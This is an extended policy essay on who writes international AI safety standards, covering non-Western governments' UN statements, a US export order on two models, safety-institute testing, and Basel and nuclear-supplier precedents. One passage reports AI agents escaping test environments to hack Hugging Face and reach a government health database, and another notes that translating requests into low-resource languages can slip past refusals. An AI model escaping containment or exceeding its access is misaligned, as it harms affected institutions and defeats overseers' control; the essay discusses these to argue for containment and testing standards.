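*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments outside China and the Western AI powers. Six of the statements show how much these governments' positions differ.

| Government | What it asked for | Would a seat on a standards committee provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape | Partly, if it can find the experts |
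| South Africa | An African stake in the rules, and more technological development in Africa | Some say in the rules, but no new industry |
| Pakistan | No use of a slowdown to hold other countries back | No, because governments and companies decide that elsewhere |
| Nigeria | Room to use AI for health, farming and growth | A little, since it could oppose needless requirements |
| India | The right to build its own models and decide how to use them | Partly, if standards leave room for national choices |
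| Argentina | No early regulation, and limited liability for companies | No, though it could resist strict standards that other countries might make law |

Barbados and Argentina disagree most sharply. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados told the General Assembly that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued that government control over AI innovation lets some people limit what everyone else can create. He promised limited liability for companies operating with AI agents. Two months later, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Mottley agreed that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

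If an agent run by an Argentine company hacked a bank in Barbados, Argentina might limit compensation to less than Barbados thought its citizens deserved. A technical standard couldn't settle who should pay, but a standard on the records that operators must keep would help both governments find out whose agent it was.

Nigeria and Pakistan both worry that rich countries' fears will slow their development, but they draw different conclusions. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivering the president's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that AI could help to wage war. But a Nigerian official who hopes that AI will improve clinics and schools will judge a draft safety standard partly by how long it delays those improvements.

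Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, was more sympathetic to calls to slow frontier development, but he told the Security Council that a slowdown must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". He said a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries or companies set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he wanted these decisions made in UN forums open to every state. He also praised the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Pakistan helped to found.

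South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, linked Africa's stake in the rules to its critical minerals and called for more processing of them on the continent. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem, though this doesn't mean India opposes common standards. A year earlier, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’* (George, 2025), an Indian statement to the Security Council, cited Prime Minister Modi's call for AI standards that uphold shared values and address risks.

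Speeches like these don't reliably predict how a country will act in a committee. The person who casts Nigeria's vote in ISO works for a standards body and may never have read the vice president's speech. Still, the statements are a good reason not to treat "the Global South" as one party that a single concession would satisfy. Türkiye's president, for example, asked for a UN convention on AI, which Argentina would presumably refuse to sign.

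### No say and no access

The Democratic Republic of the Congo made two different complaints on the same day. Foreign Minister Therese Kayikwamba Wagner told the Security Council that developing countries shouldn't be "mere recipients of standards and norms" that they had little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). In the General Assembly, Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka backed a proposed fund for building AI capacity and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, which her country exports.

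Wagner's complaint is about having no say, which a vote, a place in a working group or a trained delegation might remedy. Suminwa's is mainly about access. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that the United States and China have most of the world's advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities. A country could win every ballot in SC 42 and still have nowhere to run a model, while a rich country could buy plenty of chips without ever sending anyone to SC 42.

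Governments often complain both that they lack access to AI and that they lack a say in how it is developed and used. In a speech reported in SKN Pulse's *The Next Great Divide Must Not Be Digital* (2026), Geoffrey Hanley, the acting prime minister of Saint Kitts and Nevis, said that access to AI includes computing power, data, skills, energy and investment. He also asked for a voice in how countries develop and use the technology. Both requests are fair, but merging them lets a richer government meet only the easier one. For example, it can offer a seat to a country that needs computing power, or a training course to one that asked for a vote.

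African governments' minerals give them more bargaining power over access than over rules. A government that exports cobalt can ask a buyer to build a refinery or a data centre in return. Trading cobalt for better wording in a testing standard is much harder, because dozens of national bodies have to agree to it and most of them don't buy cobalt.

The two complaints overlap in testing, because an expert has to be able to run a frontier model to improve a safety test for it. An American order in June 2026 showed how quickly experts could lose that ability.

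### When Washington restricted two models

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an export-control directive from the American government ordering it to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said that this included its own foreign employees, and that the government hadn't given it details of the national security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

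Americans lost the models too, which accounts of the episode as a ban on foreigners leave out. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains that the directive didn't require a general shutdown. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers to make sure it complied, most likely because AI companies don't normally know their users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, called the directive an escalation in American export controls and told AI companies to consider whether they now need a way to check who their users are.

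A hospital in Nairobi that relied on one of these models would have lost it overnight, and no safety standard would have prevented that. Unless the government made an exception, the order would also have stopped foreign AI safety institutes from testing either model, because they employ foreign nationals.

The episode helps Pakistan's argument about gatekeeping, but it is hard to show that governments built their case on it. None of the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix quote mentions the directive. In November 2026 Pakistan's UN ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, told the Security Council that countries shouldn't use measures taken in the name of technological security to block others' access to technology and infrastructure, according to the Turkish news report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. His words fit the June directive and the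 older American controls on chips equally well.

At the Bridgetown summit, Mottley agreed that her government should be able to cut off a laboratory's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of the sale. A contract could give Barbados that right, but it couldn't guarantee continued access to the models, because an American company has to obey an American export order whatever it has promised its customers. The best protection against losing access is a model that the buyer has already downloaded and can run on its own machines, which is one reason freely downloadable models appeal to governments that have no laboratories.

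### What the UN route offers

A country without a seat in the smaller groups can always speak at the UN. States agreed in the Global Digital Compact to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the General Assembly set it up by resolution. The United Nations (2026) describes it as a platform for all governments to discuss cooperation and share good practice. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

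Attendance was high, although the counts differ. The civil society project CADE reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 4,200 participants and over 170 countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. If he is right, more than half of the world's governments had been absent from earlier discussions.

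The Dialogue has so far done little for standards. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes as the global AI divide, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and children, and international cooperation. Standards aren't among them. The summary calls for developing countries to gain the capacity to shape and govern AI as well as use it. But the Dialogue meets for only two days and won't meet again until May 2027, so it is unlikely to write a test method.

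The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may be more useful to a government with few experts. Its 40 members assess evidence but don't make rules. Before the Geneva meeting, they warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act. The panel has since published short briefs, including one on AI agents that act against their developers' intentions and another on building capacity. A ministry with one AI specialist can read them for free, and they don't come from a company with a product to sell. But governments and companies can ignore the panel's advice. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained in September that a handful of technology companies were bypassing both the UN and the panel, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

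The proposal closest to a safety standard came from Bridgetown on 23 November, when Guterres asked states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, clear standards and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework ready within a year. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described it as neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries would use it to build their own safety systems, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

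Guterres's framework could easily overlap with what ISO and IEC already publish on managing AI risk. It would help small countries more by recommending which existing standards to use, and in what order, than by starting another drafting process, which would need experts they don't have. The framework also faces American opposition, which small countries can't remove by attending. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Most of the leading developers are American, and independent evaluators need their cooperation to examine a model before its release.

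### Where the UN does write standards

In March 2025 ITU, the UN's standards agency, adopted recommendation F.748.44 for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. The recommendation's backers call it the first international standard for this purpose. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a new project to turn the recommendation into a global testing system.

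The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads this work, and its own safety benchmark covers "sensitive politics". Chinese experts also lead a new ITU group on embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines), which will next meet in Hangzhou. An official from Barbados is free to attend and object, but China arrived with a standard, a team and a plan for the next meeting. Arnaud Taddei, an executive at the American chip company Broadcom who chairs an ITU study group on security, told the Geneva summit that Western executives no longer know what ITU is, while his friends in China had organised themselves.

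A ministry without its own laboratory would benefit from a free and competent testing system, whoever built it. But it would want to read the test questions first and be able to add some of its own. Its seat in the ITU gives it the right to approve the system even if it doesn't understand the questions well enough to judge them.

### Does a seat bring influence?

At the same Geneva summit, someone asked the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, how the UN could give the Global South real power over AI's rules instead of "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 states was almost impossible.

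The best way to answer the question would be to count how many comments developing countries submit and how many the committees accept, then check whether that number rises after a country receives money or training. Standards bodies publish too little about who proposed what to make that easy, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it suggests that a seat alone achieves little. In SC 42, for instance, members from the Global South often abstain. Peru's victory in the sardines case doesn't show that Peru influenced the text of the standard.

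Developing countries make up about a third of SC 42's national bodies, enough to block any draft if they acted together. A broad alliance would probably fail, because countries such as Barbados and Argentina are unlikely to agree on a general policy towards AI. An alliance on one narrow demand is more plausible. If 20 countries insisted that any report on a safety test must name the languages used, the drafters would probably add this requirement to avoid losing the ballot.

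Countries can also take part as guests. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that France included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in AI discussions among advanced economies in 2026. A guest can hear the arguments early and sometimes change them. But each host chooses its own guests, so a country invited by one host may not be invited by the next.

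The schemes meant to turn seats into influence are mostly new or don't exist yet. The UN-supported network for building AI capacity has 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), but that number doesn't show whether anyone they trained has changed a standard. The global fund that Guterres wants is still a proposal. At Bridgetown, participants suggested that groups of neighbouring countries share pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. This would improve access and let local experts test models themselves.

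In July 2026 the UN launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia and Microsoft. It is modelled on the Broadband Commission of 2010, whose record gives some idea of how quickly access might improve. After 15 years of that commission's work, a quarter of the world's population is still offline. The commission may have helped some people get online, since nobody knows what would have happened without it. But a country that needs computing power this year shouldn't rely on a voluntary body to provide it.

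The new commission also has no members from civil society or universities. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics, argues that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear when AI harms those people. National seats have the same limitation. If a ministry sends an official from the capital, the people who run a helpline for abused children will know things about chatbots that the official doesn't.

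Money matters more than membership. For example, paying for an incident response team would give a country without one more influence over standards than a second seat on the committee. Gill, citing the World Bank's latest *World Development Report*, said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to incidents such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six. Suppose a new standard requires developers to report serious AI incidents to a national team within 72 hours. A country without such a team would have nobody to receive the report. It would also have had little to contribute when the committee was deciding what a report should contain, because people learn that by handling incidents.

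### A test that needs local knowledge

The UN panel's brief on capacity, published the day before the Bridgetown summit, recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages. Panel member Vukosi Marivate says models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African ones and Caribbean creoles, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*. Developers have much less text in these languages for training, and probably fewer people who can check the models' answers.

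A standard can hide this problem. Suppose it requires a model to refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests, averaged over ten languages. One model refuses 98% of them in nine languages and only 70% in Haitian Creole. Its average is 95.2%, so it passes, even though it answers three in ten dangerous requests in Haitian Creole. The obvious correction is to require a minimum for each language, so that the model would fail, and this would change only a few words of the standard.

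Correcting that weakness would help protect people everywhere, including in countries where hardly anyone speaks Haitian Creole. A person in Paris who wants help with a poison can have the request translated into Haitian Creole and the answer translated back.

Local testers would also write more realistic questions. A machine translation of an English test may contain sentences that no Haitian would write. People mix languages in the same message and use street names for drugs that appear in no dictionary. If a second AI model grades the answers and is also weak in Haitian Creole, it might rate clumsy instructions as harmless when a fluent speaker would see that they were usable.

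A strict minimum can also do harm, and Nigeria's objection to a risk-first approach applies here. A developer might decide that improving the model in a small language is too expensive and block the language instead. A clinic that used the model to explain medicines to patients would then lose it. Haitians would be better placed than a committee in Geneva to decide whether 90% is safe enough for now, or whether the clinic should get an exception. Even if Haiti had no seat, the developer could hire a few Haitian testers, which would be much better than nothing. But the testers would answer only the questions someone else thought to ask, and they would have no vote on the minimum.

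### What early inclusion costs

The language example is the best argument for bringing more countries in at the start. Replacing an average with a minimum takes little work in a working draft. Once laboratories have built their tests around the published average, the same change requires new questions and new graders, and probably leads to a dispute over old certificates. Countries that help write a test also gain people who can run it. A text that many countries could help write has a better claim to be an international standard under WTO rules.

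A larger committee is likely to have a smaller share of experts and to take longer, and some safety work can't wait. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. If these incidents justify a standard on containing agents during tests, the people best able to write it are those who have run such tests and seen them fail. Most of them work for a few companies and government institutes. Forty delegates with no experience of the subject would need months of explanation before they could improve the draft.

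Delay could also hurt the countries that inclusion is supposed to help. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can attack a bank in Barbados as easily as one in New York, and low-income countries have hardly any teams to deal with the attack. Each month spent making the committee more representative would leave them exposed for longer. Someone who cares about these countries might reasonably prefer a good containment standard written quickly without them to one that their delegates helped write but that arrives two years later.

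This objection is persuasive for containment but much weaker for tests of how models behave in ordinary use. A Haitian linguist adds expertise that a group testing models in Haitian Creole would otherwise lack. The objection also assumes that existing committees are full of people who understand frontier models, but several leading developers barely take part.

Including local knowledge doesn't require an expert from every country either. Caribbean states already cooperate through a regional AI task force. If a Caribbean organisation obtained a category A liaison with SC 42, it could appoint one linguist and one security specialist to work for a dozen small states that can't each afford their own. The two specialists would need salaries for several years, and the capacity fund Guterres has proposed would be a sensible source.

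## Should a small group of states write safety standards first?

A small group should probably write the first standards for tests that few people know how to run, as long as it decides early how other countries can join. Two older groups show why the entry rule matters. The Basel Committee wrote banking rules for a dozen rich countries and later admitted China, India and Brazil, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in 1975, still doesn't include India.

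### Three possible memberships

In 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed that the institutes help write standards in three groups. One would consist of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration at that year's AI summit. Another would either add China to these signatories or include only the United States and China. The largest would be SC 42, where the institutes would advise their national bodies.

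The proposal rates each group on responsiveness (how fast it can write and revise a standard), legitimacy (whether enough countries and interested parties take part for others to trust the result) and expertise.

| Membership | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards that would suit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Management and testing standards, such as safety thresholds for frontier models |
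| United States and China, with or without the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Management standards, such as plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology and interface standards |

The argument for a small group is that like-minded governments can agree on how much risk to accept, so they should set the thresholds. Washington and Beijing would find it harder to agree on this, but a shared plan for handling incidents could build some trust between them. Terminology and interface standards need as many users as possible. The groups could work in parallel, and the Seoul signatories could later submit their texts to SC 42.

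These ratings are judgements, and some don't fit the proposal's text. The table gives the Seoul group low legitimacy, but according to the text, the group's exclusivity might only "slightly decrease" its legitimacy. The American–Chinese group gets a medium rating, although it is expected to meet behind closed doors and to leave out companies, civil society and most of the world. Judged by how many countries take part, two governments should score lower than eleven. The medium rating makes sense only if legitimacy means acceptance by the most powerful states, a definition that wouldn't satisfy excluded countries such as Barbados.

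SC 42's low rating for expertise is also easy to change. The proposal rates the committee low because national standards bodies are generalists, but it also suggests that institutes send their own specialists to SC 42's working groups. That would raise the committee's expertise without removing any country. By contrast, the Seoul group doesn't include India, and a test for caste discrimination would need Indian experts.

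Letting the small group set risk thresholds is harder to defend. Suppose the Seoul signatories decide that developers may release a model if it has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling a major cyberattack each year. Americans might accept that risk because their companies earn most of the profits, but Barbadians would face the same attacks and earn almost nothing. The best argument for letting the small group choose is that Barbados already faces the risk, and a threshold that binds American developers is better than none. That justifies a first threshold, but other countries should have a say when the group revises it.

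### What the institutes have produced so far

A group much like the Seoul signatories now exists, so the "high" rating for responsiveness no longer has to be a guess. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the American institute's name had six months earlier. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute after a meeting in Seoul, lists the same ten members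 in July 2026.

The network's joint testing began just before its official launch. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model made by Meta. The tests covered arithmetic, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says each team recorded settings such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers. A testing standard would have to specify these settings because they can change the scores.

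The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) lists every member of the network except the United States as a participant. The testers found that safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and that the grades an AI model gave the answers didn't always match those of human reviewers.

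In July 2025 the members moved on to AI agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists the subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The European Commission concluded that traditional evaluation methods can't capture the complexity of what agents do.

The network took longer to produce written guidance. It finished its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026, 20 months after its founding. ISO's quickest full standards take about as long. The document covers only tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out the tests that matter most for frontier safety: tests of agents, deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they couldn't do otherwise.

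It is useful on the topics it covers, though nobody has to follow it. It recommends that evaluators define exactly what they are measuring, compare automatic grades with human ones on a sample of answers, and try hard to bring out a model's best performance, since a badly worded question can hide an ability.

So the network deserves a high rating for running joint experiments and a medium rating for writing things down. The 2024 proposal partly anticipated this, warning that most institutes would need wider mandates and more staff before they could write standards.

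A small group doesn't guarantee its own members an equal say either. The best-practice document is based mainly on a draft by NIST. Kenya is a member of the network, but it was commenting on a text that began in the US, much as it would in SC 42.

China can download the network's guidance like anyone else, so it misses little knowledge by being absent, but it has no influence over which tests come next. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, warned that if the summits relied heavily on the network, countries like China might feel excluded and participate less. They proposed a core group for advanced AI and a wider one to discuss how AI could serve the public interest. Countries would qualify for the core group through criteria such as their AI capabilities, expert talent and regulation.

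The provisional core has 16 members, including China and India but none from Africa or Latin America. Kenya, which belongs to the existing network, would move to the wider group. Basing membership on AI capability will always have this effect, because it lets in the rivals whose models are dangerous and leaves out countries that only face the consequences.

### The Nordic appeal and Britain's G20 plan

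On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal that tries to avoid this choice. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for enough access for independent evaluators to assess a model's risks. It asks governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

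The appeal was signed by 22 people, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. News reports counted 22 countries, but two of the signatories are Finns and one is the Commission's president. The countries include South Africa, Kenya, Singapore, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France are not among them, and that the appeal is not binding and doesn't define its thresholds.

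Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But he also sees the G7 and G20 as more focused places to make progress than the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The same article reports that the organisers chose not to ask for a pause in AI development. That probably made it easier for governments to sign.

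Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the appeal is a distraction. A global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, he says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would rather have the EU and the United States enforce the laws they already have, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. He is right about the delay, but EU and US enforcement wouldn't reach a Chinese developer that sells in neither market, and it would leave Kenya and South Africa with no part in the decisions.

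Britain has a separate plan. The day after the appeal, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised the UN that Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reports. By the end of November, the plan had become a proposed "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four aims: people should be able to control AI systems and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should benefit.

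Burnham wants leaders to agree on the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. He admitted that the world couldn't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The AI Security Institute was therefore due to publish proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Florida in December 2026, which gives Britain the advantage of writing the first draft. In October the institute had described a more modest aim, to work with companies on good practice that might later inform formal standards. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

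The table shows where eight countries stood in early December 2026.

| Country | Institutes' network | Signed the Nordic appeal | G20 member |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | No | Yes |
| South Africa | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Only through the African Union |
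| Barbados | No | No | No |

Only the G20 includes both the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that Burnham needs both. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block the compact, as could Argentina, whose president opposes early regulation. That may be why the government has also spoken of a regulatory "coalition of the willing", as The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) puts it. A coalition could write standards without the United States or China, but they would not be the single global set that Burnham promised.

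Britain also has limited power over the developers. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* mentions reports that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the British institute. If a company can withhold a model from the institute that coordinates the network, a standard that calls for independent evaluation will need the backing of a law or a large market.

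### Certifying countries and shutting out the rest

The proposals so far mostly depend on outsiders choosing to follow. Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest making it expensive to refuse. Their scheme, jurisdictional certification, would work like this:

1. States found an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for how a government oversees AI developers.
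2. The organisation examines each jurisdiction's laws and regulators, then certifies the jurisdiction as a whole. It doesn't certify companies or models.
3. Participating states ban imports from uncertified jurisdictions if AI is part of the goods' supply chain.
4. They can also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions.
5. The organisation can require both bans for certification, so a state that keeps trading with outsiders risks losing its own certificate.

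The rules would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. That is a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for identifying models with systemic risk.

Suppose a country exports $10 billion of AI-related goods a year, meeting the standard would cost it $2 billion a year, and certified countries ban these goods from uncertified ones. If certified countries buy 10% of its exports, staying out costs the country $1 billion a year, which is less than the cost of complying. Joining becomes cheaper once they buy more than 20%. Each country that joins also applies the ban, which makes staying out more expensive for the next one. A few rich states with big markets could therefore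 start the process alone, although a country that sells mainly to China could ignore them, and China could set up a rival certificate.

The threat of lost trade also changes the earlier game between Japan and Brazil, in which Brazil could get 2 units by adopting Japan's method or 1 by keeping its own. If Brazil now loses 3 units in trade by keeping its own method, it ends up with −2, so it would adopt Japan's method even if that method were worth nothing to it. Under certification, a standard can spread around the world even if it isn't any good, so it matters more who writes it.

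The founders would have to agree on the first version of the standards, because the organisation can't certify anyone without it. How fair that is depends on who the founders are. Trager and colleagues use the International Civil Aviation Organization as one of their models. Almost every state belongs to it, so the countries whose aviation authorities it audits can also help set its rules.

Another of their models is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. In 2000 it listed 15 jurisdictions as uncooperative, none of them members. Pakistan, which has warned against gatekeeping in AI, was on the task force's list for closer monitoring from 2018 to 2022. But Russia, which was on the 2000 list, changed its laws, came off in 2002 and became a member in 2003, though the task force suspended it in 2023.

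The import ban would be the hardest part to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes, and anyone can download an open model without going through customs. A ban limited to frontier models and advanced chips would be easier to enforce. The ban would also need a justification under WTO rules, since a text written by a closed group probably wouldn't count as an international standard.

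Certifying governments avoids one problem with certifying models. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations can't yet give confident assurance that a system is safe. An inspector can check that a country has a regulator with legal powers and staff, but would still have to judge whether that regulator's tests are any good.

### How the Basel Committee opened up

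The Basel Committee began as a small group. In June 1974, West German authorities closed Herstatt, a bank that still owed dollars to banks abroad. By the end of the year, the central banks of the leading Western economies and Japan had set up a committee in Basel to coordinate bank supervision.

The Basel Committee's most famous rule began with just two countries. In January 1987, American and British regulators jointly proposed how much capital, meaning the owners' money that absorbs losses, banks should hold. Japan then joined the talks, and in 1988 the whole committee agreed on a minimum of 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk.

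The committee had no legal power, so each member wrote the rule into its own law. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it. Banks wanted to open branches in New York and London, where regulators looked at their capital, and investors treated the ratio as a sign of a sound bank. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank later assessed countries against the committee's principles for bank supervision.

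Outsiders who adopted the rule were at a disadvantage because they had not helped write it. The rule counted a loan to a bank in an OECD country at 20% of its value, but counted a loan of more than a year to a bank almost anywhere else in full. A two-year loan of $100 million therefore required $1.6 million of capital if it went to a Spanish bank and $8 million if it went to a Brazilian bank, even if the Brazilian bank was safer. Japan, which took part in the negotiations, obtained a clause that let banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shares as capital, though the clause also proved to have drawbacks when Japanese share prices collapsed a few years later.

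The committee admitted more members after the 2008 financial crisis, which had begun in banks that its existing members supervised. That November, G20 leaders told the bodies that set financial standards to review their membership. In 2009 the committee grew from 13 jurisdictions to 27, adding Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa, among others. The new members could then help write the next set of rules, published in December 2010. Burnham has this period in mind for AI. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that he told the UN that the G20's small working groups of 2008 had succeeded in setting principles for each country to carry out.

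### Why India is still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on rules for nuclear exports. They published their guidelines in 1978. In 1992 the group agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to countries that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear facilities, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear powers.

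India couldn't accept those inspections without opening its weapons programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only countries that tested before 1967 as nuclear powers, so India would have to give up its weapons to join.

The group considers membership of that treaty, or a similar one, when deciding whom to admit. It was less strict with its founders. France, one of the original seven, didn't join the treaty until 1992.

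In 2008, after strong American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception that let its members sell India nuclear technology for civilian use. India promised to separate its civilian and military programmes and to accept inspections of the civilian part. It applied for membership in 2016, but every member has to agree, and China, which joined only in 2004, has insisted that new members be party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has not signed. India can now buy uranium and reactors but has no say in the group's rules for selling them.

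### What made later entry possible

The Basel Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both decide by consensus, so the veto alone can't explain why Brazil got into the first and India hasn't got into the second. Brazilian regulators could apply the 8% capital rule on their own, and did so long before the committee invited Brazil to join. India would have to give up weapons it considers essential to its security. The existing members also had different interests. Supervisors in Basel gained from Brazil's cooperation and lost little by admitting it. If the nuclear suppliers admitted India, they would reward the country whose test led to the group's creation, and other governments might conclude that they could build a bomb and be forgiven.

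A standard for testing AI models looks more like the capital rule. An institute in Beijing or Brasília can run a published test and share its results, and the other members learn from them. Controls on chips, or on test questions that could help someone make a pathogen, look more like the nuclear guidelines because they are meant to keep things from certain countries.

A group that both writes safety tests and sets export controls will find it hard to admit a country it distrusts, even when it only wants that country's help with testing. This is a weakness of jurisdictional certification, which can tie a safety standard to an export ban. It would be better for one group to write the tests and another to set the controls.

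Even the Basel Committee took 35 years and a financial crisis to widen its membership substantially, and AI developers release new models every few months. An AI group should therefore write its entry rule early, before its members have much reason to keep others out. For example, it could admit, by a two-thirds vote, any government whose institute reproduces a published test's results within an agreed margin. The two-thirds threshold would prevent a single member from blocking a rival. Access to hazardous test questions could be limited to fewer members. China's institutes would probably qualify quickly, so Washington might well reject this rule.

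## Can a shared safety standard reduce the pressure to race?

A shared safety standard can reduce the pressure to race if each side can tell whether the other is following it. Otherwise it probably does very little. A developer that skips safety tests for fear of losing to a rival won't start running them just because an ISO document recommends them. It might start if it could see the rival running them too, or if somebody could punish the rival for stopping.

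### The case for standards, and its limits

In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) fears that countries will compete for AI companies by regulating them lightly. He accepts that this kind of competition is rarer than people assume, because companies are slow to relocate and policies are slow to change, but he thinks the stakes in AI make it more likely. He expects international standards to help by spreading safe practices, building trust and letting laboratories be partly open with each other.

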